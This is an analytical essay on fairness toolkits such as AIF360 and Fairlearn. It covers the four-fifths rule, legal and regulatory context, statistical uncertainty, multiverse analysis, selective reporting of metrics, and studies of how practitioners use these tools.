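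The tutorial does not keep to the 0.2 limit. The corrected model exceeded it on its first test set, with a value of 0.248, and again on panel 21, with 0.256. The tutorial still describes the model as "still within specs" on panel 21, although it gives no other limit for the metric. It also does not explain why the limit is 0.2 instead of 0.1 or 0.3.

### The four-fifths rule

The 80% threshold comes from US employment policy. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ban on job discrimination in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, an agency divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. It generally treats a result below 80% as evidence of adverse impact, which is harm to a group from a practice that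 looks neutral. If an employer hires 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.7 and the agency has a reason to look further.

The full rule has exceptions on both sides of 80%. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if special recruiting made the applicant pool unusual. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at results from the same procedure elsewhere. They may also draw an inference against an employer who kept no data.

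The rule applies only to employment decisions, such as hiring, promotion and licensing, and covers race, sex and ethnic groups but not age or disability. AIF360's German Credit example, which compares younger and older borrowers, falls outside it because it concerns both loans and age. The care programme also falls outside it.

### How evidence became a definition

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, point out that "disparate impact" now refers to a body of law, to a court's or regulator's finding, and to a ratio in a toolkit. They trace the ratio to a 2015 paper by Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, and reconstruct the changes that turned the rule into a metric:

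1. A low ratio stopped being evidence that an agency weighs and became the definition of disparate impact.
2. The rule grew from employment decisions to any decision with a good and a bad outcome.
3. Two groups replaced the full list of racial, ethnic and sex groups.
4. The majority group replaced the most selected group as the basis for comparison.

The last change matters when a minority has the highest selection rate. Suppose a model selects 20% of the majority, 30% of one minority and 15% of another. The lowest ratio is 0.75 if each minority is compared with the majority, but 0.5 if groups are compared with the most selected group, as in the original rule. The tutorial's two-sided formula removes this problem when there are only two groups. For more groups, Watkins and colleagues consider it correct to divide the lowest selection rate by the highest, as Fairlearn's ratio does.

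Every version of the ratio requires the user to specify which outcome is favourable. Reversing the favourable label in the invented care figures changes the ratio from 0.5 to 1.125, so the result passes the tutorial's test instead of failing it.

A court needs much more than a ratio to find disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the steps in the statute. The plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that does less harm.

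A toolkit helps with part of the first step. It treats the people in the dataset as the population, but a court may dispute who belongs in the comparison. Watkins and colleagues give the example of women among the firefighters serving Brooklyn, whom a lawyer could compare with the women of either Brooklyn or all of New York City. Some claims have failed because the chosen population was too broad.

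Courts also give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule, but different tests can give different results. In a 2016 case against San Francisco, one side's expert used Fisher's exact test and found no significant disparity, while the other side's expert used a chi-square test and found one.

Watkins and colleagues checked seven fairness tools in February 2022. Six suggested an 80% threshold, and the seventh, Fairlearn, suggested none. Aequitas also applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to other metrics, including the false positive rate, although the guidelines don't support using it there.

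### The case for keeping a rough cut-off

Watkins and colleagues show that passing the four-fifths (0.8) test gives no legal protection, but a cut-off can still be useful to an auditor. Regulators with few staff adopted the four-fifths rule to decide which cases deserved attention, and an insurer with dozens of models must likewise choose which ones to examine.

Without a limit fixed in advance, a team can also explain away almost any gap as acceptable, much as the tutorial did at 0.256. Leaving a threshold out of the software doesn't stop people from using one. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, did not find one, and took 80% from AIF360.

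A ratio and a significance test can also lead to different conclusions about the same result. With 50,000 people in each of two groups, selection rates of 10% and 9.5% differ significantly, although the ratio is 0.95 and few people would call the gap serious. With ten people in each group, selecting three from one and two from the other gives a ratio of 0.67, but the gap is a single person and could easily be due to chance. An auditor who checks both measures can avoid treating a small gap as serious or a chance gap as evidence of bias.

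It is therefore sensible to treat 0.8 as a trigger for investigation. For the care programme, a limit based on the number of patients affected would be easier to defend. The invented model finds 24 of the 48 heavy users in the unprivileged group. At the privileged group's rate it would find about 34, so roughly ten patients miss out on a place because of the gap. The insurer's doctors and members can discuss whether ten is too many, but they would struggle to do the same with an equal opportunity difference of −0.20.

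### What current rules ask for

Few laws name a fairness metric, and those that do may not set a pass mark.

| Rule | Who it covers | Does it name a metric? | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Uniform Guidelines (1978) | Employers | Ratio to the most selected group | 0.8, with exceptions |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using automated hiring or promotion tools | Ratio to the most selected group | None |
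| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | No | None |
| India's TEC 57050:2023 | Organisations that volunteer | Leaves room for several | Assessors set thresholds case by case |

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The city's rules require an "impact ratio", a category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category scoring above the median.

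An audit under Local Law 144 must cover sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations. AIF360's standard ratio would not meet this requirement because it compares only two groups, but a Fairlearn table by race and sex provides most of what an auditor needs. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the audited tool without breaching Local Law 144, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

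The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including tools for hiring, credit scoring and pricing health insurance, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, criticise laws of this kind for not specifying methods, benchmarks or tools, an omission that could lead to inconsistent evaluations.

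The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards to supply the detail, including prEN 18283 on managing bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre published a voluntary standard for assessing, rating and certifying the fairness of AI systems. Assessors judge the risk of bias, set thresholds for the metrics and then test the system. Agarwal and Nene present the standard as an example of the procedures that laws leave out. Agarwal works for the government department that runs the centre, so this is a sympathetic account. A rating gives buyers a way to compare systems, but two assessors who set different thresholds could rate the same model differently.

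### The retreat from disparate impact in US federal policy

The federal government has been withdrawing support from the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race.

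The Office of Legal Counsel's main illustration is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven's fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The office reads the case as showing how fear of disparate-impact claims leads employers to discriminate.

The opinion also set a much lower bar for employers, presuming that selection procedures are job-related and allowing liability only for irrational or arbitrary practices. Former EEOC leaders object that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they also criticise the opinion for relying on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and ignoring how the majority resolved the conflict.

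Agencies are acting on the opinion, although it is not a court ruling. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC's regulatory plan projected a final rescission of its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. By October, the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. A final rule would appear in the Federal Register, where readers can check whether the four-fifths rule is still current.

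Title VII would remain in force if the guidelines were rescinded, so private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims. The EEOC also expects other agencies to keep using the guidelines. Meanwhile, some states and cities are adding requirements for bias audits of hiring tools. National Law Review therefore advises employers to keep analysing their data and retain their records.

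For health care, the more relevant law is Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its own Title VI regulations, arguing that the statute bans only intentional discrimination. A hospital overseen by the health department would need to check that department's regulations.

These arguments also affect the choice of correction. The 1991 Civil Rights Act bars employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests, which makes reject option classification and group-specific cut-offs very risky in hiring. The Office of Legal Counsel treats even a race-neutral change as discrimination if it is meant to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer that reweighs its training data to help one group could face a claim from another, whatever its ratio.

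### How certain is the number?

Chance alone can put the measured gap above or below whatever limit an auditor adopts. Suppose a model gives every patient the same 20% chance of a place, and the auditor tests it on two groups of 100. The lower selection rate will fall below 80% of the higher about four times in ten. With 1,000 people in each group, this happens about once in 80 tests.

A 95% confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For the invented model with 400 unprivileged and 600 privileged patients, standard formulas give approximate intervals.

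| Metric | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio | 1.12 | 0.91 to 1.38 |
| Gap in true positive rates | −0.20 | −0.36 to −0.04 |
| Gap in false positive rates | +0.15 | +0.10 to +0.20 |
| Gap in precision | −0.49 | −0.59 to −0.38 |

The interval for true positive rates is much wider than the one for false positive rates because only 48 unprivileged patients were heavy users. An auditor should therefore judge precision by the number of people used to calculate each rate rather than by the size of the whole test set. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many people.

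If the insurer had set a limit of 10 points on the gap in true positive rates, the result would be "inconclusive". The model very probably misses more heavy users in the unprivileged group, but there is too little data to tell whether the gap exceeds the limit. Passing the model because the interval includes acceptable values would make it easier to pass with a small sample, since small samples produce wider intervals. An auditor could collect more data, or require the whole interval to lie within the limit before approving the model.

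AIF360's metric functions return a single number with no confidence interval. Fairlearn's `MetricFrame` does the same by default, but it computes bootstrap intervals if the user sets `n_boot` (the number of resamples) and `ci_quantiles` (the ends of the interval). Fairlearn's summary gaps are never negative, so their intervals will almost always lie above 0 even when the model treats groups alike. To test whether a gap exists, the auditor needs a signed difference between two named groups.

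Bootstrapping the test data also leaves out any variation from training. Retraining a random forest gives slightly different predictions, and splitting the records differently changes any model. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reviews earlier work in which Ganesh and colleagues found that group fairness metrics varied substantially between training runs, and traced this to randomness in training. Cooper and colleagues found that a model can look fair on average even though its decisions about individuals are arbitrary, since another training run would have produced different ones.

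Which kind of uncertainty matters depends on the audit. Only one deployed model affects the insurer's members, so an audit of that model needs to account only for uncertainty from the test sample. A claim that reweighing works better than the prejudice remover compares methods, so it has to be tested by training repeatedly on many splits of the data.

### Intersections of race and sex

A model can treat racial groups equally and the sexes equally but still disadvantage people of a particular race and sex. In this invented example, each of the four groups has 250 patients, and the cells show the share who receive a place.

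| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Black | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| All | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Auditing race and sex separately gives a ratio of 1 for each, but the ratio across the four combined groups is 0.67, because white women and Black men get places at two-thirds of the rate of white men and Black women. Merging racial groups can hide a gap in the same way, as when the two unprivileged groups with selection rates of 42% and 14% were combined into one group with a rate of 28%.

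To examine an intersection in AIF360, the user has to define a group by two conditions together, such as Non-White and female. The function then compares that group with the group the user names as privileged. Users are unlikely to check a combination they don't suspect, whereas Fairlearn's table shows them all.

Groups defined by both race and sex can be very small. In the tutorial's test set of 3,166 people, a racial group that makes up 3% has about 95 members. At the average rate, about 16 of them are heavy users, or about eight of each sex. With only eight heavy users in a group, changing the prediction for one of them moves the group's true positive rate by 12.5 percentage points.

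Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If an auditor runs 30 independent tests at the usual 5% level on a model with no gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. *Same Model, Different People* also describes a method by Cherian and Candès that bounds the disparities of all groups at once.

New York's rules let an auditor leave a category with less than 2% of the data out of the ratios, as long as the auditor still publishes that category's numbers and explains the omission. This is better than dropping those people from the file, because readers can combine the numbers from several years of audits.

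### Testing how far a result depends on the defaults

Confidence intervals do not account for the choices an auditor makes about data, groups and cut-offs. Psychologists facing a similar problem developed multiverse analysis, which repeats an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and reports the whole range of results. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) adapted it to fairness in *One Model Many Scores*.

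Their task was to predict which Americans under 65 with incomes below $30,000 have public health insurance, using census data from folktables. The protected attribute was race, and the metric was Fairlearn's equalized odds difference. They listed nine decisions in building a model:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Leave out race, sex, both or neither as inputs | 4 |
| Drop small racial groups from training | 5 |
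| Rescale numeric columns | 2 |
| Group ages into bands | 4 |
| Group incomes into bands | 4 |
| How to encode ordered categories | 2 |
| Type of model | 4 |
| How to balance the split into training and test sets | 4 |
| Cut-off for the final decision | 3 |

The researchers trained a model for each of the 61,440 combinations of options. The models' equalized odds differences covered the full range from 0 to 1. Accuracy was only weakly correlated with fairness (0.19), so many models with about the same accuracy had very different equalized odds differences.

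The researchers then estimated how much of the variation each choice explained. The method of splitting the data into training and test sets, which few developers would think of as a decision about fairness, accounted for 37.5%. The cut-off accounted for 8%, and the interaction between the two for another 31%. Giving the decision to the top 10% of scores produced the fairest models on average under most ways of splitting, but the least fair when the split was balanced by outcome.

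A second study kept each model fixed and changed only the evaluation. It used two ways to compare racial groups (the majority against everyone else, or the largest gap between any two groups), two ways to treat small groups (keep or exclude them), and seven test populations, such as everyone, citizens only or Los Angeles only. This gave 28 evaluations of each model and about 1.7 million in total.

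For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 under the researchers' standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another. The two-way grouping consistently hid gaps affecting minority groups.

These ranges probably overstate the disagreement between careful auditors. The smallest racial group made up about one person in 10,000, so a few people could produce a gap near 1, and the train-test split could determine whether any of them were counted. Evaluating a statewide model only on San Francisco is also hard to justify, and Simson and colleagues strongly discourage some of the options they tested, such as excluding small groups. They studied one task and don't claim that the same decisions matter elsewhere, but their results show that a single score is hard to interpret without knowing the evaluation choices behind it.

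This need not take much computation. Testing a random 1% of the combinations identified the most important decisions almost as well as testing the full set, but was much less reliable for minor ones. Changing only the evaluation requires no training.

### Choosing the flattering variant

A dishonest analyst can pick the most favourable from the same range of results. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two forms of this practice. In one, the analyst keeps the metric but adds or removes protected attributes until the result looks good. In the other, the analyst tries several metrics and reports only those that the model passes. Publishing only the disparate impact ratio and average odds difference of the invented care model would be an example of the second form, because both look close to parity while the equal opportunity difference is −0.20.

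Simson and colleagues add a form in which the analyst keeps the same metric and attribute and changes only the groups or the test population. This form is the hardest to spot because a reader sees a well-known metric from a well-known library and has no reason to suspect that the analyst ran 27 other evaluations.

A developer can do much the same thing as fairness hacking without intending to, for example by trying three cut-offs and stopping at the first that passes. Meding and Hagendorff use the COMPAS dispute to illustrate how the choice of metric can change whether a system is judged unfair, but they do not accuse ProPublica or Northpointe of hacking. The best protection is to write down the main analysis before computing any results, then publish the alternatives alongside it.

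A multiverse analysis shows which evaluations make a model look best, so someone could use it to cheat by reporting only those. Simson and colleagues warn against this and suggest that stakeholders request the full set of results, which makes selective reporting harder.

### A multiverse for MEPS

Most of the choices for the care programme already came up during data preparation. The short list below gives AIF360's option first.

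| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 19 alone; 19 and 20 | 2 |
| Ages | Everyone; adults only | 2 |
| Unknown answers | Drop the person; keep "unknown" as a category | 2 |
| Label | 10 or more uses of care; a higher cut-off; spending above the mean | 3 |
| Race as an input | Yes; no | 2 |
| Survey weights in training | Yes; no | 2 |
| Model | Logistic regression; random forest | 2 |
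| Racial comparison | White against everyone else; white against Black; largest gap among all groups | 3 |
| Who gets a place | Best balanced accuracy; score above 0.5; top 3% of scores | 3 |

The first seven choices affect the model and give 192 combinations, and the last two affect only the evaluation and give nine. That makes 1,728 scenarios, including the tutorial's untreated logistic regression. Calculating four metrics for each gives 6,912 numbers. Repeating this over ten random splits means training 1,920 models, which is feasible on an ordinary computer because the dataset is small. An outside auditor with a finished model could run just the nine evaluations.

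The list leaves out options that are wrong, such as computing national rates without survey weights or treating −1, the code for a missing health score, as very poor health. Including these mistakes would widen the range without adding information about reasonable disagreement. The three labels also need separate summaries because they measure different outcomes, and a model can be fair in predicting spending but unfair in predicting visits.

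Counting how many scenarios pass can mislead. For example, the disparate impact ratio might lie between 0.8 and 1.25 in 1,152 of the 1,728 scenarios, while the 576 failures are exactly the scenarios that give places to the top 3%. If the insurer has places for 3% of its patients, the model fails in every scenario that matches its real use, even though two-thirds of all scenarios pass. The auditor should therefore look for the choices that change the verdict and settle them with evidence about the programme. Where no evidence can settle a choice, the report should give both results.

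### What an audit report should record

A reader should be able to repeat the audit and disagree with it. That requires:

- the decision the model supports, the outcome counted as favourable, and the reason for choosing that label
- the source and date of the data, the loading code, and the number of people in each group before and after preparation
- the toolkit, its version, and every function and argument, including the defaults
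- the four confusion-matrix counts for each group and for intersections of groups, with survey weights where they apply
- the limits for each metric, who chose them, and when, with a legal source only if the law covers that decision
- confidence intervals, the number of random splits, and the number of comparisons
- the main analysis fixed in advance, the range of results across the alternatives, and the choices that changed the verdict
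- any correction, with the number of people in each group who gained or lost a place
- a date for repeating the audit, and the changes in the population that should bring it forward

Simson and colleagues want the complete results published with the system, but National Law Review recommends that employers analyse their own data under attorney-client privilege, because a candid assessment could become evidence against them. An organisation could publish the counts and methods and keep its lawyers' interpretation private.

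## How teams use toolkits, and whether the defaults are neutral

Researchers have studied toolkit users through public code, observed tasks, interviews and surveys. The people they observed mostly copied the toolkit's own examples, which means that whoever wrote those examples made many of the audit's choices. A report that explains every choice may therefore include choices that the auditors didn't make deliberately.

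### Toolkits in public code

On 20 March 2025, Das and colleagues searched GitHub for projects that use any of 13 fairness libraries, including AIF360, Fairlearn and Aequitas. They found 1,885 candidates and kept 204 after removing those that never called the library or only shared its name. About 71% of the 204 were for learning or exploration, such as tutorials on reducing bias. The other 60 addressed practical problems, such as credit approval, patient retention or restaurant inspections.

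These shares are weak evidence of how companies use toolkits, because companies rarely publish their code. The search method also affected the shares. The researchers looked only at Python script files, so they missed notebooks, the usual format for tutorials. They also removed practical projects with a single contributor, which raised the share of learning projects. Even some of the 60 look like exercises. The code for one, which predicts how long patients stay in hospital, includes the comment "Is there significant bias in your model for either race or gender?"

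Ten of the 60 practical projects used a ready-made group metric, such as the disparate impact ratio. The other 50 used basic counts and rates, such as the number of false positives, which a developer can use to compare groups. None used a metric for individuals or for overlapping subgroups. Even among the credit approval projects, corrections were spread across all three stages, so people with the same problem were not following a shared practice. *Harmful Impacts of ML* (Balayn, 2025) likewise found that developers' concerns and practices were not standardised.

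Das and colleagues describe a project that uses AIF360 to look for ethnic bias in the Metropolitan Police's use of force. Its label records whether possession of a weapon was a factor, and the code sets 1 as the favourable value. If 1 means yes, as it usually does, the analysis treats a link to a weapon as an advantage. Another line measures how far the disparate impact ratio is from 0.5, although a ratio of 1 means equality. A group that got the favourable label half as often as the other would have a perfect score. Neither line causes an error, because AIF360 has no information about what a label means or what a user does with a metric after computing it. The researchers print the code as an illustration and do not comment on either line.

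They also studied 989 issue reports and 3,223 comments from the libraries' GitHub pages. They sorted these into ten topics with the help of a topic model, which groups texts by the words they share. Dataset use accounted for 33% of the discussions and requests for opinions for 20%. They conclude that users lack expertise in applying the libraries and checking the results.

The counts don't fully support this conclusion. The "opinion" topic includes developers debating whether their library should depend on another package, and more than half of all the discussions concern Fairlearn. The repository search is from 2025, but the trend analysis uses copies of 78 projects from October 2022.

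### Practitioners using a toolkit for the first time

Public code shows what people wrote but not why. For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues watched practitioners at work. They recruited people who had faced fairness problems in their jobs but had never used a toolkit. Forty-one responded and 11 finished the study.

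Each participant first spent 30 to 60 minutes building a model to help teachers decide who should get extra tutoring, using the records of about 650 Portuguese students. Then, in a one-hour interview, they explored AIF360 and Fairlearn, chose one and tried to use it on their model while thinking aloud.

Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive columns, and none considered whether other columns might act as proxies for them.

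Seven participants planned to predict a number, but five of them switched to a yes-or-no prediction after seeing that both toolkits supported it better. Only two participants objected to letting toolkit support determine the task. In tutoring, the switch could affect who gets help, because a pass-or-fail label treats a student who narrowly fails the same as one who is years behind, whereas a predicted grade ranks students by how far behind they are.

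Most participants copied their code from tutorials or documentation. Only one tried to reason about the implications of the choice of metric or sensitive attribute. Programmers often copy examples when they learn a new library, and a one-hour session encourages this, but participants said they would do the same at work because time is always short.

A separate survey supports these findings. Fifty-six practitioners completed at least one section and 21 completed the whole survey, so the number of answers varies by question. Fourteen of 24 said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness. When asked why they might explore a toolkit, 32 of 39 chose learning about fairness concepts. These users may first learn what fairness means from the example they copy.

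The study had only eleven participants, recruited partly through personal contacts, so it can't show how common these habits are. It is better evidence of how a toolkit's design can change an analysis. Five participants changed their task after settling on a different version, so the toolkit's limits probably caused the change.

### What leads people to adopt a toolkit, and what changes when they do

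*From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 181 software practitioners in September 2024 through Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. They rated statements about fairness toolkits on a seven-point scale and reported how often they used the toolkits. The researchers then estimated which attitudes predicted the intention to use a toolkit and which predicted actual use.

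The belief that a toolkit would work well had the strongest link to intention to use one. Its standardised coefficient was 0.47, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in the belief went with a rise of 0.47 standard deviations in intention. Habit came second, at 0.32, and was the best predictor of reported use, at 0.54. Ease of use, enjoyment, colleagues' opinions and organisational support had no statistically significant effect.

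Voria and colleagues read this as a sign that practitioners adopt toolkits on their own initiative, but the evidence is thin. A link between habit and frequent use is nearly circular, since a habit is something one does often. The researchers also gave priority to people already familiar with toolkits, so the survey may have missed those whose employers never gave them a reason to try one. In the other survey, by Deng and colleagues, 22 of 24 respondents said that stakeholder demand was important in deciding whether to test for fairness at all.

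In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) studied what changes once people have a toolkit. They interviewed 30 practitioners between April and June 2022. Eleven had used Fairlearn and nine had used AIF360. Those new to toolkits described how they would approach a modelling task, took a tutorial on one of the toolkits and then did a second task. This let the researchers compare newcomers before and after the tutorial, and newcomers with experienced users.

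The toolkits made participants more aware of fairness metrics and corrections and more likely to use them. They did not change how participants thought about wider ethical questions, such as whether to build the model at all, whether the data invade people's privacy, or how data labellers are treated. The toolkits could also foster what the researchers call a checkbox culture, in which people run the metrics without thinking about their limits. Training, personal background and especially employers' incentives influenced how critically people used the tools.

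The participants were unpaid volunteers, some recruited through the toolkits' own chat channels, so they were probably more interested in fairness than most developers. Newcomers might also have mentioned fairness more in the second task simply because the tutorial had shown them what the interviewers cared about. With those limits, the study gives some support to both sides of the argument about toolkits. The toolkits increased the use of fairness methods, and there was no sign that they made people forget harms they would otherwise have considered.

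The two studies have different implications for employers. Voria and colleagues advise organisations to build toolkits into the daily routine so that using them becomes a habit. That helps if the check suits the decision. In the care programme, an insurer could run AIF360 every month against past use of care, get a reassuring number each time and never discover that the label misses ill patients who rarely see a doctor.

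### How an example becomes a default

AIF360's web demonstration shows how designers come to make choices for users. Bellamy and colleagues found that the first mock-ups overwhelmed visitors with choices, so in the final version visitors choose only a dataset and a correction.

The program behind the page still needs protected attributes, privileged groups and metrics, which the designers supply. The model is always a logistic regression. After feedback from users, the designers also added colours to mark which values count as fair or biased. These preset choices are reasonable for a demonstration meant to introduce the subject, but they become a problem if visitors use the same settings in their own work.

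AI Fairness 360's credit scoring tutorial is for developers who may have no background in bias detection, and those without it are the least able to question the tutorial's settings. Teachers also reuse the toolkit's material. A University of Edinburgh course exercise is based on an AIF360 notebook that makes age the protected attribute, measures statistical parity and applies reweighing. Some of the commands failed when the staff tried them, so they prepared their own version.

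The MEPS tutorial has similarly been reused as the basis for *Model fairness*, a hands-on Carpentries Incubator lesson last updated in December 2024. The Carpentries is a volunteer organisation that teaches computing and data skills, mainly to researchers.

| | AIF360's tutorial | The adapted lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the model | Choosing patients for extra care | Predicting who will use the most care |
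| Data | Panels 19, 20 and 21 | Panel 19 |
| Racial groups | Non-Hispanic white against everyone else | The same, described as white and non-white |
| Favourable label | 10 or more uses of care, with the five counts listed | The same cut-off, described as "visits" |
| Models | Logistic regression, random forest | Logistic regression |
| Corrections | Reweighing, prejudice remover | Reweighing, Fairlearn's `ThresholdOptimizer` |
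| Tests on later panels | Yes | No |
| Human review | Nurses assess the recommendations | Not mentioned |
| Limit on the ratio | "Typically desired" | 0.8, presented as US law |
| Questions for discussion | No | Yes |

The lesson's biggest omission is the care programme that justified treating heavy use of health care as the favourable label. Students learn that using a lot of care is "favorable" without learning why, and they lack the information they would need to ask whether past visits are a good measure of need.

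The lesson also wrongly describes 0.8 as a limit under US law in areas such as employment and housing. The figure comes from a rule of thumb in employment guidelines. The lesson states the limit backwards too, as a ratio that can be "no larger than 80%". The tutorial does not attribute its own limit to any law.

The lesson also omits a safeguard, the tutorial's limit on bias against either group. It prints one minus the ratio, which turns negative when a correction goes too far and disadvantages the privileged group, yet the lesson describes the scale as running from 0 to 1.

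In other respects the Carpentries lesson is better for teaching than AIF360's tutorial. The tutorial automatically picks the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy, while students on the Carpentries course look at a graph and decide for themselves. According to the suggested answer, a cut-off of about 0.11 slightly improves the ratio but loses a little accuracy. The students also discuss whether random decisions are acceptable. In the example, `ThresholdOptimizer` flags everyone outside the white group who scores above 0.5, plus a random 7% of the rest of that group, so in a care programme that 7% would get their places by lottery.

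The code for this example has a flaw that students might miss. It applies `ThresholdOptimizer` to the model that reweighing has already corrected, but the lesson then compares the two methods as if they were alternatives. Any difference between the results therefore reflects the effect of adding the second correction to the first.

### Three things "neutral" can mean

A default can be called neutral in the sense that it commits the user to nothing, if the user can see the setting and change it. According to AI Fairness 360's *aif360.sklearn.datasets.fetch_meps*, users of the newer MEPS loader have to choose a panel themselves, and they can change the list of columns or keep incomplete records. But neither this loader nor the older one has an argument that changes who counts as White or how many visits count as heavy use.

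A default that is easy to change still has effects if people rarely change it. Most participants in the study by Deng and colleagues could have edited the code they copied, but only one considered what its metric or attribute implied.

A default might instead be a recommendation, the choice that experts think suits most users. Bellamy and colleagues reject this for metrics, writing that no one metric is best for all contexts and that users should choose with expert knowledge of the subject and a view about what fairness requires. Yet the web demonstration's colours and the tutorial's "typically desired" limit look like advice, especially to a beginner. A recommendation needs reasons and a statement of the uses it covers. The advice to try reweighing has some of both, because it is based on a published comparison of algorithms and applies when users can modify the data. The only support for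 the cut-off of 10 visits is that it is close to the average.

The strongest claim about a default is that it measures fairness objectively. AI Fairness 360's tutorial suggests this when it says that a model "is also unfair" because its metrics are far from 0. Similarly, the toolkit's explainer objects give each metric's ideal value "in a bias-free world".

The arithmetic is objective, since anyone who uses the same records and settings gets the same number, but whether a model passes depends on the settings. Reversing the favourable label, splitting a pooled group or moving the cut-off can turn a pass into a failure with no change to the model. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score usually cannot meet every reasonable fairness condition at once, so there is no single objective answer.

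AIF360's defaults are partly a convenience and occasionally a supported recommendation, but they are never an objective test of fairness. It therefore matters in practice who set them and for what purpose.

### The critics' arguments, tested against the software

The best-known critique concerns abstraction, the habit in computer science of isolating one part of a system and ignoring the rest. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of the whole social system of people, rules and machines, so researchers who look only at a model's inputs and outputs can miss it. The paper names five traps that such researchers can fall into. Two of its five authors, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, also helped build Fairness Comparison, the test bed on which AIF360 based part of its data loading.

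The framing trap is to study too small a part of a system. AIF360's MEPS tutorial partly avoids it, because nurses review each recommendation and give feedback. However, its metrics cover only the model's predictions, so they would stay the same even if the nurses rejected more recommendations for Black patients. An auditor could load the nurses' final decisions into AIF360 as a column of labels and compute the same gaps, so here the critique applies more to the tutorial than to the software.

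The portability trap means moving a method to a setting where its assumptions fail. The idea applies well to toolkits, since AIF360 uses the same functions for loans, bail and health care. The Carpentries lesson is a clear example, because the label kept its name after the care programme that justified it was gone. AIF360 protects against this through the three declarations the user makes, but they work only if the user thinks about them.

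The ripple effect trap is ignoring how a new system changes people's behaviour. Doctors might stop referring patients themselves once a model does it. AIF360's tutorial tests its model on later panels, but the people in those panels answered a national survey and had never been scored by the model. The test can therefore detect a change in the population, but not one that the model caused. To detect that, an insurer would need its own records from before and after the launch.

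The formalism trap is the mistake of assuming that mathematics can capture everything people mean by fairness, including fair procedures and the chance to object. Bellamy and colleagues largely concede that it cannot, writing that their metrics do not cover the full scope of fairness.

The solutionism trap is to overlook answers that need no technology. The insurer might do more good by adding places to the programme or by contacting patients who have not seen a doctor for a year. AIF360's corrections all assume that some model will make the decision. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own study, where the task left participants little room to ask whether the school needed a model.

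*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) examined what work users were expected to do with 27 AI ethics toolkits, a wider group than fairness libraries. The toolkits often recommended involving people in different roles and those affected, but mostly supported technical work by technical staff. They offered little help with power inside organisations, such as what to do when a manager wants to launch a system despite ethical concerns.

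AIF360 matches much of this description. Its tutorial names data scientists, developers, nurses and operations staff, but the toolkit gives only data scientists and developers something to run. None of its function arguments or outputs record whom a team consulted or who approved the label. A team can keep that record elsewhere, and perhaps should, since a Python library is the wrong place to settle a dispute with management. The critique applies most strongly to employers who treat the toolkit's output as all of their fairness work.

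In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) compared six toolkits, asked practitioners what they needed through focus groups, interviews and a survey, and found a mismatch between the toolkits and those needs. One need was for toolkits to fit easily into existing work. Ten of the 11 participants in a later study by Deng and colleagues agreed, and eight mentioned Fairlearn's resemblance to scikit-learn. AIF360's original interface, which uses its own data objects, meets this need less well than Fairlearn does.

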